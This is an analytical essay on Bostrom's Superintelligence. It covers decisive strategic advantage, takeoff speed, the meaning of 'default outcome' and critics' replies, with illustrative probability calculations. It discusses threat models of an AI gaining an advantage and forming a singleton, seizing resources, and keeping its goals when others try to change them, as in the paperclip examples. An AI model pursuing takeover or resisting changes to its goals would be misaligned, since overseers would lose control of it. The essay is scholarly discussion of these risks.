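A fast takeoff would produce a winner almost whatever the size of the lead, but in a longer one the size matters a great deal. To estimate it, Bostrom looks at how long it took rivals to catch up in the past. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years. Gaps have since become much shorter. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important, he gives these rough figures for how far the second country was behind the first:

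| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more, so the average of about 26 months describes none of them well.

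Six races between the same two countries are weak evidence about AI companies. Bostrom concedes that the gaps depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. He thinks large software projects might be a closer comparison, but their lags are hard to measure because developers release software in stages. He also mentions public-key cryptography, a mathematical invention that needed no factories. Academic researchers published its main ideas in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, but this became public only later. A project can therefore be years ahead without its rivals knowing.

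Theft could shorten the gaps. Spies helped the laggard in many of the earlier races, and Bostrom notes that a thief could carry an AI away on a portable memory device. But he also argues that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. That advantage comes late, though, and as long as people run the project, it has the same trouble keeping secrets as any other organization.

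### A six-month lead

Suppose that one project begins its takeoff six months before its nearest rival. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that a takeoff multiplies a machine's ability by 1,000 at a steady rate, that both projects take equally long, and that neither copies the other. If the lead L is shorter than the takeoff T, then when the leader finishes, its machine is ahead by a factor of

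1,000^(L/T).

If the lead is as long as the takeoff or longer, the rival hasn't started yet and the factor is the full 1,000.

| Length of takeoff | The rival when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Will not start for almost another six months | 1,000 times |
| Six months | Is just starting | 1,000 times |
| Five years | Is six months from finishing | About 2 times |

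The same lead could be overwhelming or minor. Both the six-month and the five-year takeoff count as moderate by the durations in Bostrom's fourth chapter, which helps explain why he thought a moderate takeoff could go either way. (In his fifth chapter he describes a slow takeoff as lasting "many years or decades", so five years might be near the border.)

The length of the lead matters as much as the speed of the takeoff. In a five-year takeoff, a one-month lead would give the leader an advantage of only 12 percent, while a 49-month lead, as with the fission bomb, would give it an advantage of about 280-fold.

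The leader's advantage also depends on how much growth speeds up during the takeoff. Bostrom gives the example of a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. If ability grows tenfold in the first nine months and a hundredfold in the last three, the leader is then ahead by a factor of about 215, compared with 32 if growth had been steady all year. Bostrom likens this to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens when the first one passes the top and starts downhill.

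Nobody knows how large an advantage would have to be to be decisive. Twice the ability might not be enough if everyone else joined forces against the leader. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, a reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men had twice beaten millions. Others replied that European diseases and many local allies had also helped the Spanish. Years later another participant answered that an AI could find human allies too. The conquests show that a small force can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, but they are poor evidence that better technology alone would be enough.

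### From advantage to singleton

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but in 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the other members could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union. No singleton formed, so in Bostrom's best historical case of a possible decisive advantage, the holder didn't take over the world.

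Bostrom argues that what keeps people from seizing power might not restrain an AI. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI's goals might make such a bet attractive. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can then throw out the other twenty-five, and so on. A single AI with one set of goals doesn't have this problem. Nuclear conquest would also have killed an almost unthinkable number of people, whereas a power with a much greater lead might disarm everyone else without killing anybody.

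From this Bostrom infers only "an increased likelihood" that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would use it to form a singleton. The increase is relative to human powers, and he doesn't say how likely such a power would be to do this in absolute terms. The likelihood also depends on who controls the AI. He accepts in an endnote that if a group of people does, their fear of being overthrown by one another may still restrain them.

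### Many powers instead of one

Bostrom devotes a chapter of the book to outcomes with several competing superintelligent agents, which he writes "might occur anyway", even if nobody aimed for them. This counts against reading him as predicting that one project will win, but it is compatible with a forecast that a single winner is quite likely.

The second half of that chapter is harder to reconcile with an ordinary forecast, because Bostrom describes several ways in which a singleton could still form later. One power might make a second breakthrough. If superintelligent researchers could develop the next decisive technology in hours, a project that completed the first takeoff a few days before its rival might have enough of a lead. Groups of identical digital workers, all devoted to the same goal, might stay united at a much larger size than any human organization could. Or the rivals might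 sign a treaty and set up an agency strong enough to enforce it, and that agency would in effect be a singleton.

Each of these could happen, but together they mean that a world with many powers would never refute the claim that a singleton will form eventually. In a passage collected on Quotewise, a quotation site, Bostrom calls that claim an open question and says he thinks it is "more likely true than not", but he sets no deadline. The end of the takeoff, however, would settle the forecast that one project will pull decisively ahead during it.

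A world without a single winner might not be safe for people either. Bostrom recalls that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. If machines could do nearly every job more cheaply than people, wages could fall below what a person needs to live. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and those who do might become very rich.

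### Would there be a sudden jump?

In a comment on Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team might need to defeat only the world's armies, or might steal what it couldn't earn. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output. At a 1,000-fold increase, its $1 trillion would still be less than the world's militaries had. He also expected governments to be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm to get away with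 stealing everyone else's.

This arithmetic depends on the starting budget. A company that already spends $50 billion a year would reach $10 trillion with a 200-fold increase. Christiano allowed that the value of resources might change abruptly, so that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources suddenly had 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely, and less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

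Christiano later defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent now. Both doublings could happen within a decade, so a takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense could be moderate in Bostrom's. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Bostrom's categories are based on how long the change lasts, while other writers ask whether progress suddenly departs from its earlier trend. Christiano's view is a serious problem for the idea of a takeoff over a weekend, but much less of one for Bostrom's forecast as he worded it.

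In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, questioned the classic arguments for a sudden jump. AI research consists of many tasks, and machines will probably take them over at different times. The feedback that Bostrom describes would then build up gradually, giving people time to notice and correct problems in weaker systems.

Other critics have addressed Bostrom's reasons individually. He suggests that a single missing insight might hold up human-level AI, and that a machine might leap far past human level once someone found it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that one insight would be enough, given the complexity of human intelligence and sixty years of slow but steady progress. In *Superintelligence 6*, another discussion in Grace's reading group, a reader asked why a machine that could read so quickly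 wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level.

That reader was right. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text long before the models could match people at much else, so a backlog of unread text can no longer set off a takeoff. The leading companies also already use enormous computing power, which leaves less spare hardware than Bostrom thought there might be. He had allowed for this, noting that the first human-level machine might come from a large project whose expensive computers would be hard to multiply.

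With those sources of a jump mostly used up, the case for a quick takeoff depends on machines improving machines. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that this could put one project far ahead, because intelligence is many separate skills, with "no one place to improve it". A defender can reply that an AI able to do research could work on all these skills at once. But rival projects with similar AIs would speed up too.

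### Elephants and mice

Davis disputes a different step, arguing that a machine could become vastly more intelligent without a matching increase in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans dominant, and Davis replies that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to people as people are to mice, but Davis asks what would happen if it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

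Readers of *Superintelligence 8*, another discussion in the same series, disagreed about this. One argued that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but had far less power because they lacked accumulated knowledge. Another pointed out that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet in a way chimpanzees never did. The first argument partly supports Davis, since intelligence alone didn't build power stations. But an AI trained on human writing would start with much of the knowledge that early humans lacked.

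Davis also argues that making a machine faster only saves time, because a slower one can do the same work if people are willing to wait. But in a race, the advantage is the time saved. If two projects are working on the same weapon and one works ten times as fast, the slower project's ability to finish eventually does little to offset the other's lead.

His broader objection does weaken the calculations above, because a thousandfold advantage in ability need not bring an equal advantage in power, and a machine that needs experiments has to wait for the results. Bostrom accepts something like this in an endnote, where he writes that access to equipment may limit how far a superintelligence excels at biotechnology and nanotechnology. A forecast of a quick takeoff is therefore not enough to establish a decisive advantage without a further argument that better thinking would lead to control of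 the world.

### The race in late 2026

No company has an obviously decisive lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models among the strongest available to the public. The best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

A gap of months is near the short end of Bostrom's historical range. Under the earlier assumption of steady growth, a three-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival at the end of a five-year takeoff, and about 32 times as capable at the end of a six-month one. Public rankings may also not show the real gap, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. As with the British cryptographers, outsiders may not know who is ahead.

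The feedback Bostrom described may have begun. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

AI can speed up research without reaching the crossover, the point where it contributes more to progress than people do. If progress is proportional to effort, people put in as much effort as before, and the models are no harder to improve, AI would have to more than double the pace of progress to pass that point. It could pass it without doubling the pace if improvements are getting harder to find.

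Faster research at one company doesn't show that it is pulling away, either, because its rivals may be speeding up too. Suppose a company is three months ahead and only that company doubles its pace. After a year it will have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with its rival's 12, and its lead will have grown from three months' worth to 15. If both companies double their pace, the lead will still be three months' worth.

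Bostrom's takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult, and it isn't clear whether that has happened. Current models are far better than most people at mathematics and programming but less reliable at open-ended work, so there may never be an agreed date. If the takeoff began in 2025, it has already lasted too long to be fast. It could still be moderate, and Bostrom didn't predict whether a moderate takeoff would give one project a decisive strategic advantage. That would depend on how far apart the leading projects are, and they keep much of the evidence secret.

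## What the book means by a default outcome

A decisive strategic advantage endangers people only if its holder would use it in a way that harms them. In Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combines this idea with orthogonality and instrumental convergence and describes catastrophe as a "default outcome". Some readers have taken that phrase to mean that a superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

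### The wording of chapter 8

Bostrom phrases both the chapter's title, "Is the default outcome doom?", and its first section heading as questions. He comes closest to an answer on page 115 of the 2014 edition, where he writes that readers can now see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence.

On the next page, Bostrom uses "may", "could easily" and "would likely" in his summary, and concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He then admits to "some loose ends", because he hasn't yet examined whether a project could keep its machine from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, or give it goals that people could accept.

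Much of the rest of the chapter sounds more certain. Bostrom describes perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. If a superintelligence with such a goal gains a decisive strategic advantage, he writes, "it is game over for humanity". This claim is conditional on both the bad goal and the advantage. Bostrom also leaves open whether someone could avoid such failures, claiming that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one.

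The chapter ends on page 126 with the conclusion that scenarios in which a machine gains a decisive strategic advantage deserve "grave concern". Chapter 9 then opens with "If we are threatened with existential catastrophe as the default outcome". "The default outcome" is a stronger phrase than the earlier "a plausible default outcome", but Bostrom puts it after an "if". A reader who forgets the "if" will think he concluded more than he did.

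### Three senses of "default"

People use "default" in at least three ways, and a pan of oil on a hot stove can illustrate them.

- What happens without countermeasures: if nobody turns down the heat, the oil will catch fire. This is a conditional forecast.
- What is most likely, all things considered: the oil probably won't catch fire, because the cook is watching it. This is an unconditional forecast.
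- What people should presume until someone shows otherwise: treat a smoking pan as if it were about to ignite. This is a rule for behaving safely, and it can be a good rule even if most smoking pans never ignite.

Bostrom's text best supports reading "default outcome" as what would happen if people took no countermeasures. He says the first superintelligence may have a random or simple goal "absent a special effort", and in chapter 9 he asks whether people can avoid the default outcome. That question would make little sense if "default" meant the most likely outcome all things considered, because such a forecast would already account for people's attempts to avoid it.

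Bostrom doesn't say how much care would count as a special effort. If any attempt at safety counts, his forecast applies only to builders who make no attempt, and there may never be any such builders. But in his story about the driverless trucks, the researchers test their machine carefully before releasing it and disaster still follows, so ordinary testing seems to be part of the default. A countermeasure would have to be something better than that, which engineers in 2014 didn't know how to build.

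Little in the text suggests that "default" means "most likely, all things considered". Bostrom can't have reached an overall forecast in chapter 8, since he doesn't begin to analyze methods of control until chapter 9. He also writes "a" default outcome, which leaves room for others, but there is normally only one most likely outcome.

There is more to be said for reading it as a presumption. Bostrom states two of his three points as warnings about what "we cannot blithely assume": that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, and that a machine with a goal such as calculating pi will leave people alone. He adds that if people search hard for a flaw in a proposed goal and find none, they should still worry that a superintelligence will find one. In an endnote he tentatively suggests a rule. Someone who has been certain N times that a system was safe, and was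 wrong every time, may give the next system at most a

1 / (N + 1)

chance of being safe. After one mistake the limit is 50 percent, and after four it is 20 percent. The rule restrains overconfident engineers, but it doesn't describe how often real systems turn out to be unsafe.

The fairest paraphrase of the sentence on page 115 is probably that, if nobody makes a special effort, creating a superintelligence may well end in existential catastrophe. That is a conditional forecast, weakened by the word "plausible". To see how much that word can matter, suppose a reader gives Bostrom's reasoning a 40 percent chance of being right. If it is right, an unguarded superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it is wrong, the chance is 5 percent. Then

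P(catastrophe without a special effort) = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.39.

This reader can call catastrophe a plausible default and still think it less likely than not, even if nobody takes precautions.

### Danaher's and Betz's reconstructions

Danaher turned Bostrom's summary of decisive advantage, orthogonality and instrumental convergence into numbered steps. He concluded from them that the first superintelligence might have the ability and a motive to act in ways that would wipe out humanity.

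That conclusion follows reasonably well, because it is only a possibility claim. But Danaher then equates it, in essence, with the claim that a superintelligence could pose a "significant" existential risk. Whether a risk is significant depends on its probability, which none of his steps provides. He also introduced the chapter as asking whether building a superintelligence is "likely to create an existential risk", but his conclusion is only that it could.

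Danaher's steps also don't show that an agent with a reason to do something will do it. A hungry man alone in a bakery has the power and a reason to steal a loaf, but he may have a stronger reason not to. To forecast that a superintelligence would take the resources people need, Danaher would have to add that nothing else it wanted was likely to outweigh its reason for taking them.

In a later recap of the argument on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, instrumental convergence applies to a superintelligence "no matter what its final goals". Bostrom's formal statement covers only "a wide range" of goals. Betz broadens the claim in the same way in his argument map, where all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible. He also states as a fact that a superintelligence would have the means to control everything on Earth. Davis doubts whether greater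 intelligence brings matching power, which is a good reason to question Betz's premise but a weaker objection to Bostrom's claim that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future.

Betz centers his map on the thesis that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome". His supporting argument has a stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence is "likely" to take control of all resources on Earth and so cause human extinction. To reach "likely", he needs a premise about which goals the machine will probably have, but his version of the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Seizing resources wouldn't by itself make a machine deadly, since one devoted to human welfare might also gather every resource it could and use them all to help people. Betz supplies the missing premise by assuming in his conclusion that the machine's goals are "non-anthropomorphic",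 or unlike human ones, and that assumption needs its own defense.

### Four possibilities and four probabilities

Suppose a reader is certain that a superintelligence could have goals that leave out human welfare, could pass its tests, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could use that advantage in a way that destroys humanity. We could infer almost nothing about how probable the reader thinks catastrophe is, because each of these possibility claims is true whether the event it describes has one chance in a million or is nearly certain.

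They need four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If A, B, C and D stand for the four steps, then

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative. They all apply to the case where somebody builds a superintelligence without a special effort to make it safe.

| Step, given the ones above it | Doubter | Undecided | Pessimist |
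|---|---|---|---|
| Its goals leave out human welfare | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| It passes its tests and its builders release it | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| It gains a decisive strategic advantage | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| It uses the advantage in a way that destroys humanity | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| All four steps | 0.5% | 16% | about 65% |

The pessimist's estimate is 130 times the doubter's, though they agree on which outcomes are possible. Evidence about training, testing or one company's lead over another might bring their estimates closer together.

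The table covers only one route to catastrophe. If several competing superintelligences could also destroy humanity, or if a person could use one to do so, the total would be higher. Bostrom gives no such numbers in chapter 8, and his wording there would suit the undecided reader about as well as the pessimist.

### Goertzel's three-headed chicken

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build human-level AI, made the best-known version of this complaint in his 2015 review. He wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discuss worst-case arguments "as if they demonstrated the likelihood, rather than just the possibility", of a terrible outcome.

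Goertzel jokes about the words "in principle" in the orthogonality thesis. According to classical thermodynamics, your head could in principle rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. Nobody worries about this, because it is extremely unlikely. Goertzel thinks some combinations of intelligence and goals could also be physically possible but almost certain never to occur.

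The chicken example shows that a possibility claim isn't enough for a forecast. It doesn't show that a dangerous superintelligence is as unlikely as the chicken. Large companies are trying to build very intelligent machines, while nobody is trying to build the chicken. Physics also gives a reason to expect no such chickens, but no comparable theory predicts which goals a superintelligence will have.

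Goertzel locates the problem more exactly by reducing the argument to three claims:

- Many possible minds would be far more powerful than people and indifferent to them.
- It is "[possible/highly probable]" that the powerful machines people build, or their descendants, will be indifferent in this way.
- Advanced machines that are indifferent to people will probably do them harm.

Goertzel accepts the claim about possible minds, but thinks nobody can know whether indifferent machines would do harm, since they might go off somewhere and leave people alone. He objects mainly to the words in brackets. He accepts "possible", but he had heard people at the organization that became MIRI argue for "highly probable". They reasoned that a mind picked at random would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel answers that engineers will design and teach the mind rather than pick it at random.

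Goertzel also objects to the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?" He says Bostrom's answer is basically "maybe", so an honest title would have been "Is doom a plausible outcome?" Bostrom wrote no matching chapter called "Is the default outcome utopia?", though Goertzel thinks someone could argue for that just as well.

This criticism is partly fair. Using the title to raise the question of whether doom is the default makes doom the starting point, and readers who miss the qualifiers will remember it. Elsewhere Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff nobody notices anything "before the game is already lost", which assumes that the machine is hostile. But Goertzel's proposed title leaves out "default", and with it the condition that nobody makes a special effort. This changes the subject from what will happen without that effort to what can happen.

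Goertzel concedes that Bostrom never writes that machines built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He hears it as an "undertone" in Bostrom's choice of topics and phrasing. That is a reasonable reading of the book's tone, but a poor basis for attributing a forecast to Bostrom, who chose his qualifiers deliberately. Still, a writer this careful about qualifiers is also responsible for how his titles and stories sound.

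### Does the argument need two kinds of intelligence?

Goertzel questions how likely the conclusion is. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question whether it follows from the premises at all. They reduce the argument to two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

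These premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control requires general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but goes further. The claim about goals requires instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the argument is invalid, like the argument that banks hold money and rivers have banks, so rivers hold money.

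They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Suppose it is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so an intellect far beyond theirs should be able to do the same. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could come to see that as a mistake. If intelligence has this meaning, the claim that any level of it can be combined with any goals needs a strong new argument.

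Suppose instead that it is instrumental intelligence. Programs that play the board game Go already outperform every human, and they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that became dangerous when it realized that more electricity, more computing power and its own survival would help it win. Müller and Cannon reply that such a machine is no longer thinking only about chess, but also about its wider situation. If it can see that killing its opponent would help it win, they ask, why couldn't it also see that some things matter more than winning?

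Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any new goal by its current one. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would therefore usually keep it, as Bostrom also argued.

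There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees, because that produces more paperclips.

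He makes a similar point about the moral thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the machine mysteriously can't have. A superintelligence can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it may answer no. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", it may well answer yes and not care.

Häggström seems to be right that a machine can examine a goal without giving it up. But his reply assumes that the machine has a definite final goal. He contrasts such a machine with people, who often don't know what they ultimately want and so try out one purpose after another. If a future machine were as unsettled as people are, Müller and Cannon's picture would be more accurate than his.

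He also admits that the objection from moral knowledge could defeat his argument if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and it would then have to act on them. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

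Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but gives it some probability and concludes that the argument still holds, because "a risk is a nonzero probability". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, and that the Tall Order has a 30 percent chance of being true. The overall risk is then 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percent, which is lower than 10 percent but not zero.

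This rescues the argument by giving it a very weak conclusion. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that the probability is above zero, including people who think the danger hardly deserves attention. But Häggström puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10 percent, in a footnote that says his reasons are in a separate book. That figure can't be derived from the two premises, because they contain no probabilities.

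Müller and Cannon's reconstruction also differs from Bostrom's own argument. They write that a superintelligence *would* be out of human control, whereas Bostrom spends several chapters on ways to keep one under control. They leave out instrumental convergence as a premise, although it is the only part of his summary that contains the word "likely". Even if their version were invalid, a critic would still have to answer Bostrom's.

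### How readers restated the conclusion

Several readers made the conclusion stronger when they retold it. Quillette's outline of the book says that the first superintelligence "will attain" a decisive strategic advantage and that the default outcome is "(very likely) doom". Bostrom wrote that it "may" attain this advantage, and his chapter title raises doom only as a question. The outline also explains "orthogonal" as meaning that a machine's goals may be at variance with human ones, which would make the orthogonality thesis partly a forecast of disaster. Bostrom uses the word to describe the relation between intelligence and goals, without implying any conflict.

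Brundage in one place reports the default as "likely to be catastrophic", but the summary at the head of his review is closer to the book. There he writes that superintelligent machines "will, if not properly managed, create catastrophic risks", which keeps the condition and refers to risks instead of a catastrophe. He also explains that a superintelligence, like a genie, would "by default" do what people asked for and not what they wished they had asked for, again using "default" for what happens without extra work.

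The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes the phrase "a plausible default outcome" correctly, but accuses Bostrom of conflating an unconditional claim with a conditional one. The unconditional claim is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of making humanity extinct, after which people could do little to stop it. The conditional claim is that *if* a superintelligence forms that goal, people could do little to stop it. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the conditional claim, which by itself gives no reason to delay AI research.

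Agar is right that the two are different, but both of his statements are about a machine that wants humanity gone. In Bostrom's main examples, the machine wants something else, such as paperclips, and extinction is a side effect. The forecast on page 115 falls between Agar's two statements, since it is about what could well happen if people build a superintelligence without special precautions.

Agar's more important argument is that people will probably take the precautions. He divides unsolved technical problems into those people can reasonably expect to solve and those they can't. Engineers in 2016 could expect to build car batteries with a longer range by continuing the kind of work they were already doing. Nobody could expect to bring back a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous. Agar puts the problem of controlling a superintelligence in the first group. He expects the first machines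 that act on their own to be clumsy, so people will notice and correct bad behavior many times before any machine is dangerous.

If he is right, catastrophe could be the default in Bostrom's sense and still be very improbable, as with the pan of oil and the attentive cook. But the comparison with batteries leaves out the deadline. If a better battery comes ten years late, drivers just have to wait, whereas Bostrom argues that a method of controlling a superintelligence must be in place before the machine becomes superintelligent. Whether a method would be ready in time depends partly on how gradual the takeoff is.

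### Whether a modest probability is enough

Someone who reads Bostrom as making a weak claim can still think that it matters a great deal. If about 8 billion people are alive when a catastrophe kills everyone, a 1 percent chance of it is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

A program that reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8 million lives on average, not counting people who would have been born later. You don't have to expect the catastrophe to think the program worthwhile. Even Müller and Cannon, who consider the standard argument unsound, say that the danger deserves investigation because so much would be lost if they were mistaken.

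Goertzel reports a version of this reasoning that starts from a low chance of human-level AI but may still rely on a strong conditional forecast. As he reads Bostrom, the risk deserves careful attention if there is "even a 1 per cent chance" that human-level AI is coming soon. Goertzel also takes Bostrom to think that such AI would then very likely lead to disaster unless people met very particular conditions. If "very likely" means 90 percent, the chance of disaster is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent. If the chance of disaster given arrival is instead 1 percent, the overall chance is 0.01 percent.

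This kind of calculation can't be done without a probability, and knowing that something is possible isn't enough to provide one. A catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people is possible even if its chance is one in a trillion, but the average loss would then be 0.008 deaths. Agar compares fear of superintelligence to fear of an alien invasion. He is glad that a few people think about each of them, but doesn't want either to distract from other problems or delay the benefits of AI, such as better treatments for cancer. Both are possible, so anyone who thinks superintelligence deserves more money and attention than aliens has to argue that it is more probable, or that people can do more about it.

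Possibilities can also support opposite policies. Goertzel points out that advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies, so either building it or not building it could cause extinction. Suppose AI would add 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction but remove 2 points of risk from engineered diseases. Abandoning AI would then raise the overall risk, but would lower it if the figures were reversed.

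Agar defends accepting some risk from AI by comparing it to a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is usually worth it. The comparison supports weighing risks against benefits, but joggers choose the risk for themselves and endanger only their own lives, while AI could end the human race. Those differences justify demanding a much smaller risk from AI than from jogging, but they don't justify rejecting every risk above zero, which would rule out almost any powerful technology.

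Häggström is wary of the phrase "nonzero probability" because, he says, people hear it as "very small". He says he doesn't rely on Pascal's Wager arguments, in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny chance. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be alarming without such an argument.

How probable a catastrophe must be to justify a response also depends on the response. Paying some researchers to study the control of superintelligence costs little, so a small chance of disaster could justify it. If AI research stopped, many people might die whom better medicine would have saved, so stopping it requires a stronger case. Calling catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" is probably enough to justify the research on control. Agar objects to delay, and to answer him Bostrom's defenders would have to say how plausible they think the catastrophe is and how likely people are to prevent it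 without slowing down.

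## Bostrom's later writing and what changed in it

After *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote and spoke more about what people could gain from advanced AI. In 2026 he published a paper arguing that, for people now alive, building superintelligence could be worth even a high risk of catastrophe. The paper surprised readers who knew him for his warnings, and some wondered whether he had stopped believing them. He could have become more willing to accept the risk without thinking it was any lower, for instance because he gave more weight to the benefits.

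### From "frightened" to "fretful"

Bostrom was always partly an optimist, and the title of a 2019 IAI interview, *A Frightened Optimist On The Future of Humanity*, reflects both his fear and his optimism. In 2023 he told Florence Read of UnHerd that existential risk could mean extinction, but also getting permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state", such as a worldwide surveillance regime that nobody could overthrow. Under this definition, as under his 2014 one, never building superintelligence could also be an existential catastrophe if it left humanity far short of what it might have become.

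Readers disagreed about how much Bostrom's views had changed. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* described him as worried that alarm about AI might cause technological stagnation, and called this an "about-face". A forum post, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, argued that one commentator's description of his remarks implied a stronger claim than he had made. Another forum reader summarized an interview in which Bostrom reportedly thought the risks still got slightly too little attention, but feared that people might go too far in responding to them and never build human-level AI, which he would consider tragic. If the summary is accurate, he was still concerned about the risks of AI when he began to worry that it might never be built.

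Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with their lives in a "solved world", where machines could do all the work. In 2025, Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* quoted him as saying that "the goal is full unemployment" and called him a "fretful optimist". In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, a 2026 WIRED interview, Levy asked him what had changed since *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also called himself a "fretful optimist" and said that his excitement about what AI could do for people was consistent with a real possibility of things going wrong.

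*Deep Utopia* assumes a good outcome rather than forecasting one. Bostrom told Levy that the book starts from the postulate that everything goes extremely well, and then considers what a good human life would be like. When Levy doubted that governments would share the wealth even if AI produced enough for everyone, Bostrom answered, "You might be right."

### The odds he has given

Bostrom has given few numbers. *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, reported that he rarely makes concrete predictions. The most widely circulated figure, a risk of doom of "less than 50%", comes second-hand from a forum comment about an early lecture on the book. Another commenter put Bostrom's 2014 estimate at less than 20 percent. The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a deadline or a condition. For example, if there was a 50 percent chance that anyone would build superintelligence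 and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if they did, he could have given the risk as 20 percent overall or as 40 percent assuming superintelligence is built.

The evidence that his estimate later rose is second-hand too. According to a forum participant's paraphrase of an interview with Liv Boeree, Bostrom said it had gone up, at least when he counted dangers other than AI. He reportedly also said that superintelligence now looked likely to come somewhat sooner, and that slow and moderate takeoffs had become more credible compared with fast ones. The participant advised people to listen to the recording instead of relying on the paraphrase. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, a rise in an estimate that includes other dangers doesn't show that he thought AI had become more dangerous.

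His own words are clearer about the direction, though he gives no number. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked Bostrom whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so fashionable. Bostrom replied that it would have been better if his warnings had proved false, because the world would then be safer. He called the difficulties people now seem to have with alignment "an unfortunate vindication". He probably would not say that if he had decided the danger was small.

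### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

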